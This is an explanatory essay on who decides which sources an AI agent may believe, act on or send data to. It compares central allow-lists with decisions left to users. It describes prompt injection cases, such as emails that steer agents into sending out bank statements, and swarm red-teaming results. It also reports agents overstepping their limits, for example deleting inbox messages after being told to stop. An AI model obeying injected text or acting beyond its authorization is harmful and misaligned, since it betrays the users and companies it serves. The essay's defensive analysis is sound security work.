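# Centralized versus decentralized control over which sources an AI agent may trust

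## What it means for an AI agent to trust a source, and who can decide

An AI agent is an AI model that plans and takes actions using tools, for example to browse the web, run code, send messages or move money. It depends on sources, meaning anything outside the model that gives it content or receives data from it, such as a website, a file, a tool server or another agent. Some sources are mistaken, and some belong to people who want to make the agent act against its user, so somebody has to decide which sources an agent may read, act on and send data to. Control is centralized when one authority decides for many agents, and decentralized when individual users decide for themselves or a decision emerges from the judgments of many people. Computer security has long used both, from company lists of permitted software to the organizations that vouch for the identity of websites.

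At a hypothetical manufacturing company, an agent has access to the accounts mailbox, a web browser and a payment account. Each morning it reads the emails from suppliers, looks up information such as an exchange rate or a supplier's registered address, and pays the invoices that are due. One day an email arrives from a packaging supplier with an invoice for €4,200 and a note that the supplier has changed banks.

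### Three kinds of trust

Trusting the packaging supplier can mean believing it. The agent then accepts the email's claims that the company owes €4,200 and that the supplier has a new account. A false claim is enough to do damage, even if the email contains no instruction. An honest supplier that mistyped its account number would cause a wrong payment just as a fraudster would.

Trust can also mean letting the source influence what the agent does. Some influence is unavoidable, because the purpose of an invoice is to bring about a payment. But supplying a value for an action the company has already requested, such as the amount or due date, is very different from choosing the action. If the supplier's email includes an instruction to skip the usual approval step or search the mailbox for last quarter's bank statements, and the agent follows it, the supplier is choosing the agent's actions.

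The remaining kind of trust is sending data to the source. An agent does this when it replies to the supplier and, less obviously, when it fetches a web page, since the request is also a message to whoever runs the site. An agent can therefore leak the contents of a mailbox just by looking something up. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry association of AI developers, describes how attackers trick an agent into visiting a custom-made web address that has private data included in it.

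In everyday business, the company may trust a source in one of these three ways but not the others. It may believe a central bank's website about exchange rates but have no reason to send it anything. It sends salary data to a payroll provider but would not want the provider's messages to trigger payments. It has to correspond with a new supplier long before it should take that supplier's word on a change of bank details. If the company simply labels each of these sources "approved", an agent that treats approval as one permission will grant all three kinds of trust where the company meant to grant one.

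Attackers can do more harm when an agent does more than believe what a source says. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes two cases that show the difference. In one, a user asks an agent for help finding an apartment, and text planted in a listing leads the agent to recommend that listing regardless of the user's criteria. The harm is limited to a bad recommendation. In the other, a user asks the agent to deal with the night's emails, and one of them misleads it into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. For this second attack to work, the agent has to believe the email, let it redirect the task, and be able to send the result out.

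### Why an agent mixes them

An ordinary payment program keeps its instructions separate from its data. The programmer writes the instructions, the supplier's invoice fills in certain fields, and nothing a supplier types into the "amount" field can become a new step in the program. A language model lacks this separation because the company's standing rules, the clerk's request, the body of the email and the text of a web page all enter the same context, the running text from which the model works out what to do next. A sentence in an email can have the same form as a sentence from the clerk.

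Developers try to restore the distinction by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's and user's instructions outrank anything in a document or a tool's output. This helps a good deal, but the model learns only a tendency to follow the hierarchy. It can still fail, because it has to judge each time whether a sentence is information about the task or an attempt to change it.

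Prompt injection exploits this weakness by getting the agent to follow instructions in text it was only meant to read. The indirect form is the one that matters for the choice of sources. In this form, the attacker never talks to the agent directly, but leaves the instructions in a web page, document or email for the agent to find.

Early prompt injection attacks were crude commands. The more effective ones now resemble scams that target office staff, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). The paper gives the example of an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email opens with small talk, refers to a meeting the previous Thursday, lists plausible tasks about a restructuring, and mentions in passing that the reader's assistant has full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing,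 the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process.

OpenAI doubts that filters can screen out such messages before the agent reads them, because recognizing a well-made attack amounts to recognizing a lie, often without the context that would expose it. In the invoice example, a supplier's true message and a fraudster's false one contain the same words: "We have changed banks." *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 kinds of attack, planted in the files, program output and other material that agents met while doing 40 realistic computing tasks. On a subset of cases in which attacks usually succeeded, off-the-shelf safety filters still let about 44% through. Stronger warnings in the agent's own instructions worked better, cutting the attacks' success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though they reduced the quality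 of the legitimate work in some models.

### How often attacks succeed

By autumn 2026 the leading models had become hard for people to fool. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public contest among human attackers worked against recent Gemini models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether this meant the problem was solved. They built 100 scenarios in which a model uses one set of tools for a user's task but also has access to an unrelated set. In one, the user books a tutoring session, and the booking system's reply contains the attacker's text. The attack counts as a success only if the model's next step is a specific call to an unrelated tool, in this case one that records a patient's blood pressure and pulse, with nearly every detail as the attacker intended.

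The attacker was a group of sixteen AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and a table of their best attempts. Each agent could test 20 versions of the text, for a total of 320. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, the group succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within the full 320. It succeeded in 90 scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash, an earlier and lighter model, and in 99 against each of three leading models with downloadable weights.

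Three features of the experiment make these figures higher than the invoice agent's owner should expect. The researchers had switched off the defences that Google places around its models. They had also deliberately given the attacker harmless goals, so a model could not block an attack by recognizing a theft. A model would presumably resist a request to pay a stranger more often than a request to log a pulse. Finally, the attackers could see how the target responded to each version of an attack, which someone emailing a company blind cannot do, though they could practise on the same publicly available model. In a smaller test with the outer defences on, Kurakin and colleagues succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries, against the weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash.

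The quality of the attacker mattered at least as much. Argon withstood 150 attempts in at least 96% of scenarios when weaker models directed the attack and could not read its reasoning, but in 87% when the attackers ran on Argon itself. A near-zero attack success rate on a security test may therefore not hold once attackers have a better model.

That caution applies to the best results on record. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the company's published account of how it tested the model) lists no successful attacks on browser-using agents across 129 scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers got through 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Kurakin and colleagues did not test Claude, so these results don't show how it would fare against 320 coordinated attempts.

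An attack's chance of success also depends on the setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes few failures when attacks came directly through the chat and more when they came through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach an invoice agent. Results can vary widely even for one model, as figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 show. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases (57.1% with safeguards on). If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed. The lower figure suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some situations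 and fail on all 200 attempts in others, and a company will not know in advance which applies to its own agent.

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for it by August 2026. An agent that opens every email sent to a public address lets attackers try as often as they like. So although the model's judgment has become good, it cannot be the only safeguard between a supplier's email and the payment account, and someone outside the model has to set limits.

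### Who can decide

An administrator can decide, typically with an allow-list that names the permitted sources or destinations and blocks everything else by default. The company's IT department might list its forty regular suppliers and one bank, and the agent would then ignore emails from anyone else.

The user can decide. The accounts clerk who works with the agent approves a new supplier when one appears, or confirms a payment before it goes out.

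Many parties can decide together through a reputation system that combines their judgments. The agent would deal with a supplier if enough other companies, or the right ones, had vouched for it.

Alternatively, the decision can be tied to the task. The agent has no standing trust in anyone and instead receives a capability, which is a specific, limited and revocable permission that both names a resource and authorizes its use. For example, a capability might allow the agent to pay a particular supplier up to €4,200 today, into the account on file. Someone still has to write the rule for issuing the permission.

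"Centralized" control can mean control by at least three different authorities. The first is the model vendor, which decides for all its customers at once. OpenAI, for example, chooses which links ChatGPT will open only after the user approves them. The second is the employer, since vendors let organizations switch features on or off for their staff. The third is the operator of a registry, a catalogue from which agents or users obtain tools and connectors. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers route outside tools through directories of vetted ones while still allowing users and companies to add their own. A company that leaves its agent on the default settings is leaving these decisions to a central authority outside the company. This matters because a careless decision by a vendor or a large registry can expose everyone who relies on it, whereas a careless entry on one employer's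 list exposes only that employer.

In most products, several parties share these decisions. For a single agent, the vendor may decide which actions need confirmation, the employer which mailboxes the agent can open, and the clerk whether a given payment goes ahead. Different people can also control different kinds of trust. An employer might let staff choose what the agent reads but keep a tight central list of where it may send money. The Frontier Model Forum notes that restricting an email agent to known senders, narrowing its view of the inbox, or letting it write only to approved recipients would each reduce the risk of a leak. Each restriction also makes the agent less useful; for example, an invoice agent can't do part of its job if it can't read a new supplier's first email.

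### Four measures of robustness

These arrangements can be compared by their robustness, which has four parts here. The first is the likelihood of compromise, which is the chance that an attacker gets the agent to believe, do or send something it should not. The second is spread, which is how many agents, accounts and companies a single compromise reaches. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the harm still possible after an attacker has compromised a component and the remaining controls have acted. The third is time to detection, which is how long the compromise goes unnoticed. The fourth is time to revocation, which runs from detection until the withdrawal of trust has taken effect everywhere.

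Detecting attacks deserves more attention than it usually gets, because agents can't be relied on to alert people to them. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs. When an attack failed, the agent usually continued its task instead of stopping in a way a person would notice.

For losses that build up steadily, the measures combine in a simple way. If a compromise reaches *n* agents, each of which misdirects an amount *r* per day, and detection and revocation take *D* and *R* days, then

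total loss ≈ *n* × *r* × (*D* + *R*),

and multiplying by the likelihood of compromise gives the expected loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraudster's bank details replace a supplier's and the agent sends €4,200 a day to the wrong account. The real supplier complains after ten days and the company needs one more to correct the record, so the loss is €46,200. If 500 companies' agents took the false details from a shared directory and each company had to find out for itself, the loss would be €23.1 million. If the directory's operator noticed and corrected the entry for everyone within a single day, it would be €2.1 million. A shared authority raises *n* and may lower *D* and *R*, and much of the disagreement between centralized and decentralized control is about which effect is larger.

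The formula does not fit data theft. An agent can forward a whole mailbox in under a minute, and revoking trust afterward does not bring the data back. The risk from this kind of trust therefore depends almost entirely on likelihood and spread, since withdrawing trust quickly protects only later victims.

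## The case for central allow-lists

A central allow-list keeps an agent's limits outside the model, in a program the model cannot alter. Companies have long controlled ordinary software this way, and by 2026 the main agent vendors had built versions of this control into their business products.

### From a request to a revocation

Suppose the invoice agent tries to look up a new supplier's registered address on a national company register's website. The request first goes to a gateway, a program that checks each of the agent's requests to outside sources against the list. If the register is on the list, the gateway passes the request on. If not, it blocks the request, records the attempt and returns a message that company policy forbids the site.

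The gateway refuses connections to any site that isn't on the list, so nobody has to recognize an attacker in advance. If a fraudster sets up a website this morning, the agent can't send data there this afternoon. A blocklist would protect only against known threats.

The gateway also checks only the destination, so a well-written email may fool the model but won't get it access to an unlisted site. The Frontier Model Forum values limits of this kind because an attacker cannot override them by changing what the model reads. Repeated attempts helped the attackers in Kurakin and colleagues' work, but a gateway that works correctly blocks the 320th attempt to reach an unlisted site just as it blocks the first.

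A refusal can also stop legitimate work, so the clerk needs a way to ask for an exception. A reviewer, usually in the security team, then decides whether to list the site, for which agents and for how long. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, recommends telling people which limit stopped the task and what evidence would justify an exception. Reviewers should see the proposed action, the data it affects and where the data would go. The name of a familiar service is little help, because searching a ticketing system and changing its records carry different risks even though both requests go to the same place.

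Logging helps a company detect attacks sooner. OpenAI advises recording who started each task, which agent carried it out, what the agent tried to do and where, who approved it, and what changed. Events take time to reach the log. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) sets a target of logging 99% of them within 30 minutes. OpenAI keeps the files for 30 days, so a company needs its own saved copies to investigate an older leak.

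An administrator revokes trust by deleting the entry from the allow-list, but this may not be enough. OpenAI points out that ending a task might not cancel an access token that another service already holds, and that cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way. The company has to end the task and cancel the credential, then check that both worked.

### What goes on the list

Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot* describes an allow-list that limits the agent in the Edge browser to domains an administrator has authorized. Blocked sites take precedence over allowed ones, so a company can accept Microsoft's ready-made list of common work sites and then block some of them. Anthropic offers similar lists for Claude in Chrome, its browser extension, and recommends starting with a restrictive list and widening it over time.

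However, an agent may have other ways onto the internet. In Anthropic's example, an administrator can forbid the web-fetching tool in Claude Code, its coding agent, but if Claude can still run commands, it can reach any address with download programs such as curl. An allow-list of network destinations prevents this, because the operating system enforces it on whatever the agent runs. This list matters most for preventing data theft, but it is coarse. If the company's email provider is on it, the agent can still email bank statements to anyone.

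A list of connectors governs which outside tools the agent can use. Many connectors are MCP servers, programs that offer agents tools or data through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. Under the system in GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026), an administrator can identify a permitted server by its web address, by the exact command that starts it, or by its name. Only the address and the command provide security, since users choose the names and could call any server "accounting". Even an exact command doesn't fully determine what code runs. Anthropic notes that Claude Code compares the command and its arguments with the list but ignores environment variables, background settings that can change what code a program loads when it starts.

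A permitted connector may still do more than the company wants. An accounting connector, for example, might make payments as well as read invoices. OpenAI therefore lets ChatGPT administrators approve individual actions and restrict the values an agent can fill in. The manufacturer could let its agent email only addresses at its suppliers' domains and search only messages from approved senders.

A list of skills works differently because a reviewer has to read what is inside each one. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task, such as matching invoices to purchase orders. The company wants the agent to follow these instructions, so a malicious skill can take control without a trick. Under the procedure in Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*, an employee submits a skill, and the reviewer sees every file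 and, for an update, what has changed. The reviewer approves a fixed version, which colleagues keep until a reviewer accepts a new one, even if the author goes on editing. Enterprise customers can add an automatic scan for malicious content, though Anthropic warns that the scan does not replace a review checklist.

An allow-list must block unapproved tools as well as list approved ones. GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) explains that a company's own registry makes approved MCP servers easy to find and install, but blocks others only if the administrator also turns on a "Registry only" policy. However, according to GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement*, the policy checks only a server's name or identifier, and users can get around it by editing a configuration file. GitHub now recommends a central settings file that users cannot override.

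### Controls on offer in 2026

OpenAI's enterprise guide treats the list as an inventory in which someone is responsible for every entry. OpenAI tells companies to record which agents may use each tool and what effect they expect it to have. If an update lets a read-only tool change data, OpenAI advises blocking the new action until the responsible person has reviewed it. Companies should also have an emergency way to disable a risky tool, and practise responding to a compromised one before they give agents broad autonomy.

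OpenAI does not present the inventory as sufficient. Its guide describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount might both be within the rules, but the agent would be committing the company to a contract nobody asked for. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

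OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a stricter setting for people who handle sensitive data, which cuts ChatGPT off from many live outside services. ChatGPT then browses only saved copies of web pages and loses its agent mode and deep research feature. The setting aims to stop data from leaving, which is the last step of an attack, but a prompt injection in an uploaded file can still distort ChatGPT's answer. In company-managed workspaces, connected apps also keep running unless administrators restrict them separately.

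A vendor's controls may not cover all of its products. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT's rules for custom connectors do not directly govern Codex on a programmer's computer. An administrator who has restricted ChatGPT still has to write separate rules for Codex.

The default settings matter as much as the available ones, because many administrators will leave them alone.

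| Product | Before an administrator acts | What an administrator can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Code | Users can connect any MCP server | A fixed set of servers, an allow-list, a blocklist or a complete ban |
| Anthropic: Claude in Chrome | On for Team plans, off for Enterprise plans | Lists of allowed and blocked sites |
| Anthropic: skills that employees publish | Team plans generally skip review; Enterprise plans skip it if automatic scanning is on | Review of every version |
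| OpenAI: ChatGPT apps | New Enterprise workspaces start with a set of popular apps switched on | Limits by app, role, action and permitted value |
| Microsoft: Copilot browsing in Edge (preview) | Unavailable until the administrator allows some sites | Lists of allowed and blocked sites |

When sources are allowed by default, the vendor may not have examined them closely. Anthropic checks connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but does not audit the security of any MCP server. Claude Code users can add their own entries to their administrator's allow-list unless the administrator locks it. In an Anthropic app that searches scientific papers and runs analyses, a filtering program on the computer, rather than the model, enforces a list of network destinations, but each member manages that list by default.

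### Why one list might be safer

One argument for central control is that specialists can judge a source better than the employees who want to use it. An accounts clerk who comes across a new connector wants to finish the invoices, has a minute or two to decide and has probably never seen a malicious connector. A specialist can find out who runs the server, test the connector on dummy data and compare it with recent attacks. This level of checking is practical because one review serves the whole company. If 300 employees each spend two minutes on a connector, that takes ten hours in total. A specialist could examine it for four hours and still use less than half that time.

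Uniform rules also protect the company from its least careful employee. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker offers a malicious connector to all 300 employees, and each independently has a 1% chance of approving it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A specialist with the same error rate would approve the connector only 1% of the time. But that mistake would affect all 300 agents, so the expected number of compromised agents is three under either arrangement.

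The safer approach depends on the type of harm. If a single compromised agent can steal a shared customer database, a central list with a 1% risk is far better than separate lists with a combined risk of 95%. If the harm grows with the number of compromised agents, as with misdirected payments, a central list helps only if the specialist makes fewer mistakes than the employees do or the company can correct mistakes sooner.

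Central lists let companies correct mistakes quickly. Administrators can block a tool for the company's agents with a single command in the Microsoft 365 admin center. Changes take time to arrive, though. New browsing rules can take up to 90 minutes to reach computers running Edge, and Claude Code checks for new central settings hourly. If a company removes an MCP server supplied through those settings, open Claude Code sessions disconnect from it when they read the change, but an unattended run keeps the server until the run ends. At the earlier example's rate of €4,200 a day, a 90-minute delay costs about €260 per agent, whereas an employee who takes a week to act on an emailed warning costs the company €29,400.

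Central approval also makes someone accountable. Microsoft recommends that companies decide separately on each pairing of agent and MCP server, which leaves an auditable record of what they approved and why. Separate decisions also limit what an attacker can reach through one compromised agent, whereas switching everything on gives every agent access to every tool. After a loss, a company can find and correct the reasoning behind a central approval, but if 300 people decided separately, there may be no common reasoning to correct.

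The case for central allow-lists is based on expert judgment. Neither OpenAI's guide nor the Frontier Model Forum's brief compares incident rates at companies with and without central lists. Several vendors that recommend these controls also sell them.

### Evidence from ordinary software

Application allow-listing, in which a computer runs only the programs on a list, has a longer record. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone describe the method in *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (SP 800-167, 2015), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The guide recommends it especially for high-risk environments, where security matters more than the freedom to run any program. It advises companies to identify programs by the publisher's digital signature or by a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, because an attacker can easily give a malicious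 file a permitted name. GitHub and Anthropic make the same point about the names of MCP servers. The guide also advises a trial period in which the system only records what it would have blocked, so that administrators can find legitimate programs they forgot to list. It does not measure how many incidents the method prevents.

Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, includes application control in the Essential Eight, its baseline set of defences. The agency judged that at least 85% of the intrusions it responded to in 2011 used unsophisticated techniques that four measures together would have mitigated: application allow-listing, prompt updates to applications, prompt updates to operating systems, and tight limits on administrator accounts. The figure is the agency's assessment of past cases. It does not isolate the effect of allow-listing or compare organizations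 that adopted the measures with similar ones that did not.

Adoption has been slow even where governments require it. In 2024, 15% of Australian government bodies in the agency's annual survey had reached the second of three maturity levels across all eight measures, down from 25% a year earlier, after the agency tightened its requirements. These figures don't show how much of the difficulty came from application control, but they suggest that a company that decides to have a strict list may still fail to maintain it.

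Agents are also harder to secure with an allow-list than programs are. A program can be identified by its hash, which changes if the file changes, but a web address can stay the same when its contents change. An application allow-list also only has to stop unknown code from running, whereas an agent can do damage after reading a plain sentence from a permitted source. The record on ordinary software therefore supports blocking unknown tools by default, but it provides much less evidence about whether an agent is safe with the sources on its list.

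### Staff who go around the list

An allow-list protects only the agents that must use it. If the approved agent cannot open the websites the accounts clerk needs, the clerk may forward the invoices to a personal account and use another agent there, outside the company's gateway and logs. OpenAI itself warns that controls can push people toward less governed tools if they make legitimate work difficult, though it gives no data.

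In the 2024 Work Trend Index, a Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people, 78% of those who used AI at work said they brought their own AI tools. The survey predates today's agents and did not compare strict employers with lenient ones, so it cannot show that strict allow-lists cause this behaviour. But by 2026 the problem was large enough for vendors to build products to address it. Microsoft (2026) announced a "Shadow AI" page that shows administrators which devices employees are using to run an agent called OpenClaw and lets them block common ways of running it.

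Whether this behaviour cancels out the benefit of a list depends on how common it is. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a compromise per agent if the company has no list, *a* the chance for an agent that obeys a list, and *u* the chance for an unapproved agent. If the list drives a share *s* of agents outside the company's control, it still lowers the average risk as long as

*s* < (*p* − *a*) / (*u* − *a*).

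Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of agents are compromised without an allow-list, 1% when they follow one, and 10% when they operate outside it. The list then reduces compromises if fewer than a third of agents operate outside it. The true threshold is probably lower, because the security team has no logs for the unapproved agents and will notice later if they are compromised.

Supporters of central lists reply that a company should make exceptions quick and easy to get. To do this safely, the Frontier Model Forum suggests testing an unlisted tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before giving it access to real data. GitHub lets central administrators allow individual teams to define their own lists on top of a company-wide baseline. A company can also protect its data directly by registering its email domain with OpenAI, which blocks employees from connecting corporate systems such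 as SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, to their personal ChatGPT accounts. This doesn't stop employees from using another vendor's agent.

The advice to grant exceptions quickly is plausible, but neither it nor the warning about strict controls is backed by measurements. Quick decisions also leave less time to review each request. The case for central lists depends on the specialist having more time per request than the clerk would have had, but a reviewer with fifty requests to clear in a morning has little more. A company can reduce the load by quickly approving low-risk requests, such as reading a public website in a session with no access to private data, so that the reviewer can spend longer on connectors that move money or send data out.

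## The case for letting each user decide, and how well users judge

A company could avoid the reviewer's queue by letting the accounts clerk decide which sources the agent may trust. She deals with the suppliers every day, and she is at her desk when the agent needs an answer. Agent vendors already leave many decisions about sources to people like her.

### How agents hand over the decision

Users make their broadest decision when they connect an account. When someone connects ChatGPT to another app, OpenAI shows them which data the agent may access, how it may use that data and what could go wrong. If the clerk connects the accounts mailbox, that single approval covers every message in it, including a fraudster's email that arrives next month.

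Approving a site is a narrower choice. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that limits which folders the agent can change and which internet domains it can reach. Claude works freely inside those limits, and the user has to decide only when Claude tries to go beyond them, for example by connecting to a new domain. ChatGPT also asks before it opens certain links.

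Users also approve individual actions. ChatGPT's agent pauses before steps such as completing a purchase, and OpenAI tells users to check both the action and the information it would share. For sensitive sites such as a bank's, OpenAI designed a "Watch Mode" to stop the agent if the user looks at another tab. Soon after launch, the software developer Simon Willison tried to trigger it at GitHub and at an online bank, but both times the agent carried on after he switched to another application (*Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025).

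A user who is tired of the same approval request can often approve it permanently. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these choices, notes that coding agents from GitHub and OpenAI let users approve either one action or a whole session or longer. Once a user gives the longer approval, the agent acts without asking.

These controls work only if a program outside the model enforces them. Yan (2026) describes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and kept going when she told it to stop.

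The Model Context Protocol, the common interface for agents and tools, leaves this enforcement to whoever builds the product. Under its specification, users must understand and agree to every use of their data, and an application must get consent before it calls any tool. But by the specification's own convention, "must" is binding only in capital letters, and here it is in lower case. Capitals appear only in the advice that developers build sound consent screens, which is a "SHOULD". The Model Context Protocol (2026) page on tools also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, without prescribing how an application should ask.

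A product can therefore follow the protocol by showing the clerk the name of a tool and an "Allow" button. Under the specification, developers should also distrust a tool server's descriptions of its own tools unless they trust the server. If a consent screen repeats such a description, the clerk may be reading text the attacker wrote.

### Why the user might be the best judge

The clerk knows things that aren't on any list. She may remember that the packaging supplier mentioned a new bank on the phone last week, or that she never ordered anything from the company that just sent an invoice.

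Tests of an automated reviewer show how much this knowledge matters. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks risky actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this model let through 17% of actions in a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the employee had agreed to the action. For example, an employee who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change would know at once that they had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

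A central list also can't cover every legitimate need. The manufacturer will keep finding new suppliers, and some will need an answer before a reviewer is free. Browser makers faced the same problem because lists of dangerous websites occasionally included harmless ones. Chrome and Firefox therefore showed warnings that people could override, rather than blocking the sites outright.

Another argument is that people should be free to take risks with what is theirs. A freelancer whose agent shops with her own card gains the convenience and bears any loss, and she may reasonably accept more risk than her neighbour would. The argument is weaker for an employee, who saves a few minutes while the company stands to lose €4,200. It is also weaker for private mailboxes, because they contain other people's messages.

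Finally, when users decide separately, an attacker can't reach every agent by corrupting one central list. In the earlier example of 300 employees and a malicious connector, the average number of compromised agents was the same with or without a central reviewer, but the worst case was larger with one. If each compromised agent misdirects one €4,200 invoice, separate decisions cost the company about €12,600, whereas a central reviewer's rare mistake compromises all 300 agents and costs €1.26 million. A company that could not survive the larger loss has reason to prefer separate decisions.

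This protection depends on people making different mistakes. But users of one product see the same prompt, with the same wording and default button, so an attack that fools one clerk is likely to fool others. Without a central list, the company also loses the ability to revoke trust quickly, since an employee who spots the malicious connector has no automatic way to warn the other 299.

Willison objects to the whole approach, arguing that security decisions are an unfair burden on almost any user. How fair that burden is depends partly on how well people make such decisions, which researchers have measured since long before agents existed.

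### Lessons from phones and browsers

Before installing an app, users of early Android phones saw a list of permissions describing everything it would be able to do. They had to accept the whole list or give up the app, and most paid the list little attention. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports on a survey of 308 Android users and on laboratory interviews with 25 others, who were also observed choosing and installing apps. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions allowed, and 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed.

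But one in five laboratory participants knew about the permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues suggested that these people could protect everyone else if app reviews spread their opinions.

Browser warnings worked better than many security experts expected. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed 25.4 million warnings shown to users of Chrome and Firefox who had agreed to share data. They counted how often people overrode each kind:

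| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. The exception, Chrome's identity warning, often appeared because of a harmless fault in a website's setup, so overriding it could be sensible. Chrome also repeated the warning on every visit, whereas Firefox saved a user's decision. Someone who left one faulty site and visited another nine times would have overridden 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Part of the gap between the browsers therefore comes from how often each one showed the warning.

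Users still showed signs of fatigue. Chrome users overrode the most common identity error, a certificate from an unknown issuer, 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for an expired certificate. They also overrode the more common error faster. Requiring more clicks to get past a warning did not reliably deter users, and those who seemed more technically skilled ignored some warnings more often than other users did.

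Google then redesigned the look of Chrome's identity warning to steer people toward the safe choice. In a field experiment, the share of people who heeded the warning rose by nearly 30 percentage points. After the new design became standard in Chrome 37, the share rose from 37% to 62%.

These results are over a decade old, and browsers had two advantages that agents lack. First, browser designers knew which button they wanted people to press. When an agent asks to pay an invoice, the right answer is usually yes, so a design that steered users toward refusing would mostly stop legitimate work. Second, browser warnings were rare. The Chrome installations in Akhawe and Felt's data that showed any identity warnings showed fewer than four each in about a month. A coding agent can ask that many questions in a few minutes.

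### How people answer agents

Users approve nearly all of the permission requests that agents make. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.99% of them.

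A better test of users' judgment is whether they notice a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and testers caught only six that it missed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

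The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may well have been less careful. Akhawe and Felt cite a laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic also published its figures to justify making auto mode the default. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to the test setting, which did not change during a session, though testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

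Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use, though its comparison was less rigorous. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

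In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Anthropic's software now makes many decisions that users previously made, although the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to critical systems themselves.

A permission prompt at least shows the user an action to judge. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when a compromised agent deceives them during ordinary work. They gave 303 participants realistic tasks in nine scenarios. In one, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's recommendation of a job candidate. Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack and 2.7% correctly identified it, though 75.3% had felt confident that they could spot the risks of AI. Technical experts often did worse than others because they trusted the agent's process and paid less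 attention to its output.

Programmers also miss an agent's mistakes when nobody is attacking it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden faults. People who missed the hidden faults were often highly confident, and many ran only generic checks that could not have revealed them.

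The accounts clerk probably has more in common with the people in Yan's experiment, none of whom worked in software. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding travel insurance for $12 or reading private messages. Participants who approved or rejected each action separately blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

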